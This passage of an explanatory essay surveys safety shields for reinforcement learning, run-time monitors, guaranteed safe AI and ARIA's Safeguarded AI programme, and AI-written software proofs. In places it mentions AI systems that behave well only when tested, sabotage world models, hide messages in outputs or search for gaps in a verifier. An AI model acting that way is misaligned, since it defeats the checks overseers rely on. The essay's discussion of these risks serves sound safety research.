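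The proof assumes that the abstraction covers everything the environment can do. Including events that never happen only makes the shield more cautious than necessary, but leaving out one that does happen invalidates the proof. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) makes the same assumption, and its model has to include every possible outcome, however unlikely. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable because the shield can't identify dangerous actions without one.

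### The water tank

The running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second. To limit wear, the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. An agent learns to save energy by choosing when to open the valve.

In the worst case, opening the valve adds 2 litres a second for three seconds while nothing flows out. A tank at 94 litres would then reach 100, which is full, so the shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could drain before a closed valve may open again.

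Now suppose a surge in the mains pressure pushes the inflow to 3 litres a second, a rate the abstraction does not include. The agent opens the valve at 93 litres, as the shield permits, and the level rises to 96, 99 and then 102. The tank overflows even though the shield worked as designed.

A smaller surge would have done no harm, because the limit of 93 litres leaves a litre to spare. The tank stays below 100 litres as long as the inflow is less than about 2.33 litres a second. The shield could also have handled the larger surge if someone had anticipated it and made the abstraction allow an inflow of 3 litres a second. The shield would then have forbidden opening the valve when the tank held more than 90 litres, and the agent would have lost the use of only three litres.

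The surge also permanently disables the shield. In the game, any event outside the abstraction counts as a win for the system. Without this rule, the environment could win by doing something the abstraction says is impossible, and the program might find no shield. But after such an event, the shield permits every action. If a surge lifts the tank from 50 litres to 53 in one second, the surge itself does no damage, but from then on the shield will let the agent leave the valve open until the tank overflows.

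The agent might well do that. In one version of the method, whenever the shield replaces an unsafe action, the agent credits the reward to the action it originally chose. The agent therefore never learns to avoid unsafe actions, so Alshiekh and colleagues say the shield must stay on after training. Even if only one opening in a million brings a surge, then, the harm may extend beyond that opening. A designer could make the shield raise an alarm and close the valve instead, but the proof covers only environments that fit the abstraction.

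### Allowing some risk

In many environments, no action is completely safe. A *probabilistic shield* uses a probabilistic model of the environment to block actions that are too risky. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines an action's risk as the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The designer might limit this risk to 5% over the next 15 steps. If every action exceeds the limit, the shield permits the least risky ones. The paper's software builds such shields and connects them to standard training programs, but the user must supply the model of the environment.

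Small errors in the probabilities do limited harm, because they change the estimated risk only slightly. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, calculated how accurate the model has to be. Their shield simulates possible futures in a learned world model. To estimate the chance of staying safe for n steps to within ε, they require the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and learned predictions to be at most

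ε² / (2n²)

in every state. For 20 steps and an error of 0.1, the model may misplace no more than about a quarter of one percent of the probability at each step. Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption "quite strong" and say that it may hold only once the agent has explored every part of the environment, though accuracy in the parts that matter for safety might be enough.

Tests on three simulated robot tasks compared the shield with a baseline that only penalised unsafe behaviour. In the easiest task, the shielded agent that used the simplest penalty committed 9,354 violations during training and scored 17.3, while the baseline committed 24,996 and scored 19.2. In the hardest, the same shielded agent committed 29,720 violations and scored 10.6, while the baseline committed 52,157 and scored 15.8. Even with the shield, the thousands of remaining violations would be too many for a physical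 robot.

### Learning the model from accidents

If nobody can supply a model, the agent can collect data for one, but it will do some unsafe things along the way. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, started with a shield that permitted everything. After every 1,000 training episodes, they built a new model from the agent's experience and a new shield from that model. During training, they assumed that an untried action would leave the agent as safe as before, since blocking all untried actions would have stopped it from exploring. They recommend treating untried actions as unsafe once training ends.

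They tested the method on 24 grids with slippery tiles and pits. In one set of grids, where the direct path ran close to the pits, the agents fell in almost every time at first. In a medium-sized grid from this set, agents with learned shields began reaching the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and agents without shields took about twice as long. In the two largest grids, agents without shields still weren't reaching the goal consistently after 30,000 episodes. In another set, where the pits were farther from the best paths, the shields made almost no difference.

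Thousands of falls are acceptable in a simulation, but on a road or in a chemical plant, the first accident might be the one the shield was supposed to prevent.

### Allowing for every model that fits the data

A model learned from a small sample can also give false confidence. Suppose an action leads into a pit 10% of the time and the shield's limit is 5%. If the agent tries the action ten times, there is a 35% chance that it never falls in. The *maximum-likelihood estimate* of the risk, which here is the observed frequency of falls, is then zero, so a shield that uses this estimate permits the action.

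A *robust shield* uses the worst value in a range of probabilities. After ten tries without a fall, the 95% confidence interval for the risk of falling extends up to 31%, so the robust shield blocks the action. With so little data, it would block a harmless action too. But if the true risk were 1% and the agent had fallen twice in 200 tries, the interval would extend only to about 3.6%, and the shield would permit the action.

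Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a shield of this kind keeps the total risk within the designer's limit, provided the true probabilities lie within the intervals. The intervals in their experiments had an overall confidence level of 95%. They compared four shields in six simulated environments, including a version of Pacman in which the agent had to collect coins while keeping its chance of meeting a ghost below 5%. One shield used the true probabilities. The other three were learned from between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. One of these used maximum-likelihood estimates, and the other two were robust, one with a list of every possible transition and one without.

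With small and moderate samples, the maximum-likelihood shield often failed to meet the required level of safety, although it often earned high rewards. The robust shields met the safety requirement. They earned less reward when data were scarce, but came close to the shield with full knowledge as the samples grew. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples gave intervals too wide to guarantee the required safety, so the designer could not build a robust shield, but would learn this before the agent started.

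The proof is stronger evidence than the measurements. Each safety figure came from 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs, which is too few to reliably tell 95% from 90%. The samples also came from a simulator, where the program could try dangerous actions without consequences.

Data alone cannot show that something never happens. Even after a thousand tries without a fall, the risk of falling could still be about 0.4%. The version without a list spares the designer from listing every event, but to rule out transitions that have never appeared, it needs a correct assumption about the smallest probability any possible transition can have. Suppose the designer of the water tank assumes that nothing possible is rarer than one in a thousand, but the surge occurs in one opening in a million. After enough samples, the method will almost certainly conclude that there are no surges.

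### A shield that changes during training

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to gather data while staying safe. The method is given the possible transitions but not their probabilities. It estimates these from the agent's experience and rebuilds the shield at regular intervals, by default every 1,000 episodes. The researchers tested 21 configurations across five simulated environments, with 100 runs of each configuration.

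In most environments, agents with the standard adaptive shield committed about as many violations during training as agents whose shield used the true probabilities. The effect on reward was clearest in two environments. In Crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. In Gravity, it collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. The table shows the results after training.

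| Shield | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.57 | 40.1% | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Adaptive, looks 50 steps ahead | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| Adaptive, looks 100 steps ahead | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| Adaptive, looks 200 steps ahead | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In Gravity, an agent whose shield had the true probabilities earned a reward of 19.86, and 4.5% of its episodes were unsafe. With the standard adaptive shield, which looks 100 steps ahead, the agent was about as safe but earned less than half as much because it was uncertain about the probabilities. In Crossroads, a shield that looked only 50 steps ahead gave no protection because too little of the danger fell within those 50 steps, a problem that better probabilities would not have fixed.

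Assuming the worst did not always make the agent safer. In a task where an aircraft must avoid another plane, the agent found a mediocre route early and collected a lot of data about it. Alternatives looked dangerous because the agent had rarely tried them, so the cautious shield kept it on the first route even though a safer one may have existed. Updating the shield more often made this worse. With an update every 250 episodes, 12.9% of the trained agent's episodes were unsafe, compared with 7.0% with an update every 2,000 episodes. In Gravity, more frequent updates made the agent safer but reduced its reward.

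To keep the shield from confining the agent like this, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield when exploring, which meant taking a completely random action in 5% of steps. Without these exceptions, the agent missed better routes in Gravity and one other environment. Their standard method for estimating probabilities also has no statistical guarantee. An alternative with a guarantee needed more data, and its estimates were sometimes still too imprecise to be useful.

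They also measured the gap between the estimated and true probabilities, averaged over all states and actions. Most of the improvement came with the first update. After that, the agent mostly collected data about routes it already used, and the estimates for the rest of the environment stayed poor. This is sensible, since the agent can only learn exactly how dangerous a place is by going there. But if something pushes the agent off its usual routes, it enters areas where the shield's model is least reliable.

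### Checking the model while the system runs

A *run-time monitor* can check whether the model still matches what happens. ModelPlex, an algorithm in the KeYmaera X theorem prover, derives such monitors from a safety proof. A *controller monitor* checks each proposed action against the rules the proof relies on. A *model monitor* compares successive sensor readings and checks whether the model allows the change between them. In the water tank, it would flag any rise of more than 2 litres in a second.

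When a check fails, a fallback controller takes over. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) proves that this keeps the system safe if the agent proposed a bad action, because the fallback can replace the action before it takes effect. A wrong model is harder to handle because it shows up only in physical effects, and there is "no way of reverting time". The paper's proof of recovery in this case requires the fallback to act from the start of the violation, before the monitor has any evidence of it.

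If the surge into the tank starts as soon as the valve opens at 93 litres, the monitor detects it one second later, at 96. An emergency closure would then prevent the overflow, though it would cause some wear on the valve. But if the inflow is a normal 2 litres a second at first and surges only in the third second, the level goes from 93 to 95, 97 and then 100, so the monitor doesn't detect the surge until the tank is full.

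A monitor also depends on accurate inputs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a monitor is valid only if the system correctly translates physical conditions into the terms the monitor checks. If the tank's gauge sticks at 95 litres, the readings will fit the model while the tank overflows. The arithmetic can also introduce errors, because ModelPlex produces formulas about exact real numbers, which computers can only approximate. To address this, *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes another tool, VeriPhy, that turns the formulas into machine code with its own proof of correctness.

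Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, use model monitors to choose between several models. The designer prepares a list of models, each with a proof that certain actions are safe if that model is right. The agent takes only actions that are safe under every model on the list, and it drops any model that an observation contradicts. In one version of the method, the agent deliberately chooses actions that will eliminate models.

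Suppose the tank's pump delivers exactly 2, 3 or 4 litres a second, but the agent does not know which. At first it has to allow for 4, so it may not open the valve when the tank holds more than 87 litres. It opens the valve at a lower level, and the water rises by 1.5 litres in the first second. At most 1 litre can have flowed out, so the pump must deliver 2 litres a second. The limit therefore rises to 93 litres, and the agent has been safe throughout.

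This works if the true model is on the list. If the pump delivers 5 litres a second, the agent may open the valve at 87 litres and overflow the tank. It may also see a rise of 4.5 litres in one second, which contradicts all three models. The list is then empty, and the rule that an action must be safe under every remaining model no longer excludes any action. The original shield has the same gap after a surge. In both cases the designer has to add a fallback, because the proof does not supply one.

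### When the fallback relies on the same picture

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 miles per hour.

Cruise's lawyers hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. Its technical report, published in January 2024, found that the taxi's software had mistaken the crash for a side impact. The pedestrian's legs were in view of a camera on the car's left side until the car finally stopped. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

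The taxi did not have a formally verified shield, but like the systems above, it detected that something had gone wrong and switched to a fallback. The software chose to pull over because it mistook the collision for a side impact. Pulling over makes sense after a side impact because it gets the car out of traffic, but it was the worst available action with a pedestrian trapped underneath. The taxi stopped for good only when it detected that its wheels were turning unevenly, a check that did not depend on knowing what it had hit.

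In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. It told NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, that after some crashes the software could make a car pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise estimated that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A million miles of test driving would therefore have had at most about a 10% chance of revealing the problem.

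Cruise changed the software so that its cars would stay where they were after a crash like this one. Staying put is not always safe either, for example on a railway crossing, so a car that chooses between fallbacks needs some model of its situation. Stopping until a person has looked under the car requires much less of that model, but it leaves more cars blocking the road.

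## Guaranteed safe AI: proofs about a model of the world

The shield for the water tank needs a model of only one tank and one valve. *Guaranteed safe AI* extends the same kind of argument to AI systems capable enough to run a power grid or design new molecules. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) defined the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and grouped several earlier research plans under it. They argue that testing alone cannot justify trust in systems this capable, because testers may miss a serious fault and a system may behave well only when it recognises a test. They want developers of dangerous systems to supply a quantitative guarantee, such as a proven upper limit on the chance of a given harm.

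The definition of guaranteed safe AI states that the guarantee holds relative to a world model, whereas most of the proposals examined so far leave their reliance on a model implicit.

### The three components

A guaranteed safe system adds three things to the AI itself:

- a world model, which describes how the AI's outputs affect whatever matters for safety;
- a safety specification, which defines the unacceptable outcomes and how likely they may be;
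- a verifier, which checks that the AI, or a plan it proposes, meets the specification in the world model.

As with a shield, nobody has to understand the AI itself, because its outputs take effect only if the verifier approves them.

The world model takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next. If the set always has one member, this is an ordinary probabilistic model. A larger set covers things the modeller can't put a probability on. For example, a drone's model might give its motor a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each flight, but allow any gusts up to 50 km/h without assigning probabilities to them. The verifier then has to show that the drone meets its specification for every pattern of gusts the model allows, taking the risk of motor failure into account.

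Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Their grades for specifications run from no specification to a complete description of everything people want. They expect most useful specifications to be much narrower, such as a rule that a vehicle must not hit anyone. Learning a specification from people's behaviour would require a model of humans, and they acknowledge that the result is very sensitive to errors in that model. Their grades for verifiers run from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read.

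### What the world model has to cover

The world model can leave out a great deal, but it must include every possible effect relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should also overestimate what could happen. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The model is vague, but a proof can rely on it as long as the temperature does stay below 50.

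There are six grades of world model:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned system that generates models of cause and effect, tested on whether it gives enough weight to models that people have made |
| 3 | One or more models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited |
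| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world |

Only level 5 removes the need for a correct model, but without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. It could prove that a chatbot never prints a word from a banned list, but not that the chatbot's advice never hurts anyone.

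Engineers can write a world model by hand if they know or control the environment, as they have for some aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this would work for an economy or an ecosystem, so they propose having AI do much of the work. A language model could write the world model as a *probabilistic program*, which is code that describes how events come about and how likely they are. Experts could then read and correct it, and other AI systems could search for surprising consequences of the model. Ammann would not automate the whole process, because the AI's mistakes or deliberate sabotage could then end up in the model.

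Human behaviour is especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing things each person might do and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. This avoids predicting which one a person will do, but it can make a system useless. A self-driving car that allowed for any pedestrian stepping out at any moment could hardly move along a busy street.

In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023), Dalrymple accepts this risk. If the provable limits are too loose, nobody deploys the system, which is disappointing but not disastrous. A model that leaves something out is more dangerous, as in the case of the water tank's shield.

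### The risk outside the proof

A proof gives the chance of harm if the model is right, but anyone deciding whether to switch the system on needs the overall chance of harm. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to get from one to the other. They were writing about the risk that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, but their formula applies to any safety argument. If X is the harm and A means that the argument is sound, then

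P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose harm has a probability of one in a million if the model holds. There is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and harm then has a probability of 10%. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. About 99.9% of that risk comes from the second term, which the proof does not address. The table shows how much different improvements would help.

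| Improvement | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | about 1 in 1,000 |
| The proof shows a risk of one in a billion instead of one in a million | still about 1 in 1,000 |
| The chance that the model is wrong falls from 1% to 0.1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| A fallback prevents nine in ten of the harms that a wrong model would cause | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Both of the last two | about 1 in 90,000 |

As the chance of a wrong model falls to zero, the total falls to the figure in the proof, so in this respect the protection weakens only gradually as that chance grows. Nobody can measure the chance precisely, but Ord and colleagues argue that rough estimates are enough to show the problem. They cite a study estimating that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to the top journals. They also describe the safety analysis for an American accelerator,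 which put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that it was flawed. Two researchers did find a flaw, which they corrected, after the accelerator had been running for five years.

An argument can fail through its theory, its model or its calculations. A verifier that checks every step of a proof almost eliminates errors in the calculations, but does nothing about errors in the theory or the model. Ord and colleagues illustrate a model failure with the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Its designers predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but that range covered only the reactions in their model, which left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The omitted reaction raised the yield to 15 megatons, and fallout killed a fisherman on a Japanese boat.

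Independent arguments can reduce this risk, but a second world model adds less if its builders relied on the same textbooks or the same AI as the first team.

The chance that the model is wrong about an approved plan also depends on where the plans come from. Suppose a verifier approves one in ten safe plans and, because of gaps in its world model, one in a thousand harmful ones. If half of an AI's proposals are harmful, about 1% of the approved plans are harmful. If 999 in every thousand proposals are harmful, about 91% of the approved plans are, even with the same verifier and model. The share would be higher still if the AI searched for the gaps. A developer therefore can't measure the model's reliability on plans from a cooperative AI and assume it will be as reliable on plans from an AI that may be hostile.

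Dalrymple and colleagues allow for model error in a simpler way. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe in the model for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 99% for ten steps but only 37% for a thousand. They suggest approving an AI for a short period and then checking again. But after a hundred ten-step approvals the bound is still about 37%, unless each check also corrects the model or catches errors before they do harm.

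### Whether a good enough model is possible

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that strong guarantees about the physical world are out of reach for now. For example, before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed, with software accounting for around a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would have lowered the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

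Dickson also notes that no drone or self-driving car comes with a proof that it will not crash, although such a proof would be extremely valuable. In a comment on the essay, Martínez Suñé objects that guaranteed safe AI does not promise a failure rate of zero, since a specification can allow a small probability of harm. This corrects a misreading, but the allowed probability would still have to be very low. Dickson says that a guarantee that a DNA synthesis machine has only a 1% chance of producing a dangerous pathogen would be far less interesting than a guarantee that it never will.

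The two sides disagree most clearly about DNA synthesis. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a system that keeps the risk from each sequence below a set limit. Dickson replies that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a human body of 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

Ammann answers that safety does not require predicting the whole illness. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pairing lets the virus enter a cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies because it overestimates the danger.

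The reply makes the problem much smaller, though Ammann concedes that it is still beyond current abilities. But the test is conservative only about viruses that enter cells in this way, and it leaves out other dangers. Dickson mentions that someone could also use gene-editing tools to insert harmful DNA directly into a cell. A toxin could also do harm without infecting anyone.

Dickson also objects that even a perfect model needs accurate data about the starting conditions. Google researchers produced 1.4 petabytes of data by mapping about a millionth of a human brain. Ammann replies that a model that only sets limits doesn't need exact starting conditions. This works if small differences at the start stay small. Ammann therefore recommends the approach for areas that scientists understand well and where chaotic behaviour does not dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

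In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic commenting on Ammann's reply called the claim that useful conservative models are feasible "risible". The critic may be right about the most ambitious applications, since nobody has built such a model for them. The evidence is better for narrower tasks. The shields that use ranges of probabilities earned nearly as much reward as a fully informed shield once they had enough data, although only in small simulated environments.

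### People in the model

Another commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anyone could make a conservative model of human psychology. Ammann had described the approach as suitable for AI systems that might be able to manipulate people. A model that allowed for every way a person might respond to a message would probably rule out almost every message.

Ammann does not recommend the approach for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular people do. The AI would instead stay isolated and produce solutions to narrow technical problems. To prevent the AI from hiding a message in a solution, the verifier could require proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only provide that solution or decline to answer.

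Dalrymple's 2023 plan deliberately leaves the world model vague about how people behave. A planner that can't predict how people will respond to an argument can't design a plan that depends on persuading them. In this case, a less detailed model could be safer, and accurately modeling how people react to language would make the system easier to misuse.

### Whether a fallback rescues the guarantee

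Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor the system while it runs and switch to a trustworthy backup when observations contradict the world model. The critic who dismissed conservative models thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but pointless if there really were a guarantee. However, as the model-doubt calculation shows, the guarantee holds only if the world model is correct, and a backup reduces the risk from errors in that model.

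Ammann describes a design in which the verifier only has to show that, for at least the next two steps, a powerful controller will keep the system in a state from which a simpler backup can bring it to safety. If the next steps would take the system out of those states, the backup takes over. This is much easier than proving the controller safe indefinitely, but a model also determines which states count as recoverable. As in the case of the Cruise taxi, the backup can fail if it relies on the same mistaken model as the controller it replaces.

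*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sets out a research agenda for world models that track where they are reliable. Suppose a warehouse robot has mostly used the main corridor and now finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe. The robot has rarely been there and has never encountered the forklifts that use it, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified. This approach would help in places the robot has seldom visited, but not with a new danger in the main corridor.

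### Making the assumptions explicit

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing tool, argues that a world model shifts the problem rather than solving it, because developers would still have to convince people that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time examining specific threats directly.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a formal model at least lets regulators and outside experts challenge them. This is an advantage over training on human ratings, where the assumption that raters know what happened appears nowhere in the finished system. It helps most with written assumptions that look wrong. Omissions are harder to spot, and the people who audit a model may overlook the same things as those who wrote it.

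Engineering offers some support for relying on imperfect models. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory helped reduce the rate to below 0.4% per decade. But engineers could learn from each collapse, which may not be possible if an AI system's first serious failure is a catastrophe.

Aircraft controllers are a closer precedent, because engineers have proved properties of them using hand-written models. But aircraft designers control much of what the model describes, including the engines and the conditions in which the aircraft may fly. Someone writing a proof about a DNA machine or an economic policy would not have that control.

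In cryptography, a proof of security normally assumes limits on what an attacker can do. For example, it might assume that the attacker can read every message but can't measure how much power the computer uses. Such proofs have been very useful, but real attackers don't have to stay within these limits. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. They propose verifying the hardware as well and making it tamper-proof.

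This would also help with Dickson's last objection, that a buyer can't easily tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, but agrees that people would also need to trust the hardware.

### What happened to the Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. The original plan had three technical areas: developing languages and tools for world models, specifications and proofs; training AI systems to use those tools; and applying the results to physical systems such as energy grids. The programme's goal was to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

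In November 2025, the programme stopped selecting a team for the second area, the machine-learning work. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that leading AI models had improved faster than expected, so many of the abilities this team was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway. The £18 million set aside for the work went to the tools instead. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

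The programme then dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications, although existing projects continued. *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's web page for the programme, also attributes this change to companies making high-risk AI openly available, which the plan had assumed they might not do. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. By November 2026, ARIA was spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects.

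Ammann's programme thesis, also called *Safeguarded AI* (2026), formally cancelled the machine-learning area in May and renumbered the remaining areas. It concluded that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead.

The programme now pursues its ambition to model the physical world mainly through its tools. It still aims for a common mathematical language for systems that combine software, physical processes, chance and incomplete knowledge, and its list of possible applications includes medical devices, epidemics and the climate. For scientific models with uncertain causes, however, the thesis suggests that verification may have to show that a model is consistent rather than correct. A consistent model can still be wrong about the world, so proving consistency would not provide the kind of safety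 guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues described.

ARIA attributed the change of direction to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, not to failed attempts at modelling, so the change does not show that world models of physical systems are impossible. However, the programme, which ends in late 2027, will now provide less evidence than its founders intended on whether such models can be built.

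### Cheap proofs for software

A world model can come closest to being exact in software, because a processor follows published rules and a model of it can describe what every instruction should do. Until recently, the main obstacle was the labour of writing proofs. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system core with 8,700 lines of code. Verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

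In December 2025, Kleppmann forecast in *Prediction* that AI would make such proofs far cheaper. AI models make mistakes, but a small, trusted program called a *proof checker* rejects any invalid proof, so the AI can try again. People do not need to trust the AI or read the proof.

Less than a year later, the AI company Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used the model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), about 900 times as many as for seL4. They apply to the compiled code, the instructions the processor runs, so an error introduced in translating the original program cannot go undetected.

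The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. Such tests can find a crash but can't show that none exists. The new proofs cover every input within their limits, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes:

- They cover 239 entry points, the places where a test program calls into a library, and not every way in which other software might use it.
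- They apply to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes.
- They assume a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, while most computers and phones use other kinds of processor.
- They show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

The last limit concerns the specification. An image library that always returned the wrong picture without crashing would meet it, and so would a login library that accepted any password. The other limits come from assumptions in the world model, and users can make some of those assumptions true. A company that refuses files of 64 megabytes or more stays within the range that the proof covers. Engineers can sometimes make assumptions about physical systems true as well. If the water tank had a valve that limited the mains pressure, the surge that its shield could not handle would not reach it, as long as the valve worked.

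Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help with proofs long before it helped much with models and specifications. The 123 libraries confirm that AI can help with proofs. They provide little evidence about how soon it will help much with models and specifications, because the project did not have to work out how a processor behaves by observing it.

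## Methods built for a model that may be wrong

Few things follow published rules as closely as a processor does. When nobody can write an exact model, a designer can build a system that allows for errors in its model. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, but each still depends on some assumption being correct.

### A reward function as a clue

Designers write reward functions with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests her reward function on maps with dirt, grass and targets. In use, the robot meets lava, which she never considered, and her reward function gives the lava an arbitrary score.

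In *inverse reward design*, the robot treats the function Alice wrote as evidence about the one she meant. Its human model is that designers tend to write functions that produce good behaviour in the training environment. The probability that she writes a given function is proportional to

exp(β × the average true reward of the behaviour it produces in training),

where β measures how good she is at the job.

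Suppose the target is worth 20 and each step costs 1. The direct route takes six steps, two of them across lava, and a detour takes ten. Alice's function gives lava no extra penalty or reward. Since no training map had lava, any other value would have produced the same behaviour there, so the robot learns nothing about lava from her choice. If its prior gives equal probability to −20, 0 and +20 per lava step, it faces these values:

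| True value of a lava step | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −26 | 10 |
| 0 | 14 | 10 |
| +20 | 54 | 10 |
| Average | 14 | 10 |

Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot avoid the direct route, which still has the higher average reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

In simulations where lava covered 5% of the test maps, robots using this method entered it less often than robots that took the reward function literally. The method also helped when the robot had no lava detector and saw each square only as 50 numbers. It did worse when Alice's function scored squares by a classifier's labels instead of the raw numbers. The robot then had to find a simple formula in the raw numbers that matched behaviour planned on those labels, and work out how uncertain to be about that formula.

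The drawback is that the robot also avoids good surprises. It would walk around a pot of gold if the training maps had none. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) extends the method but keeps the assumption that the designer roughly succeeded in the training environment.

The worst-case rule also needs a reference point. If the designer scores staying put as zero under every possible reward function, a very uncertain robot will tend to stay where it is.

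The method still depends on knowing what the designer had in mind. Suppose the robot's records wrongly show that Alice's training maps had lava across the direct route. The robot will infer that she watched it cross lava and was satisfied. With β = 1, the probability it gives to the true value of −20 falls from one third to less than one in a trillion, and the robot crosses the lava. The true reward function must also be close to one the robot can represent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this requirement, and they also acknowledge that their model of designers, which does not allow for systematic mistakes, is simple.

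### Choosing at random from the better options

A *quantilizer* limits how hard it optimises its reward function, but does not try to correct that function. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

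The designer supplies a *base distribution*, which gives the probability that some trusted source, such as a careful person, would take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by estimated utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and draws one at random from that fraction. With q = 1 it imitates the trusted source, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary optimiser.

Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. An action outside the top share has Q(a) = 0, and one inside it has Q(a) of at most D(a)/q. So for any cost c(a) that is never negative,

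Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

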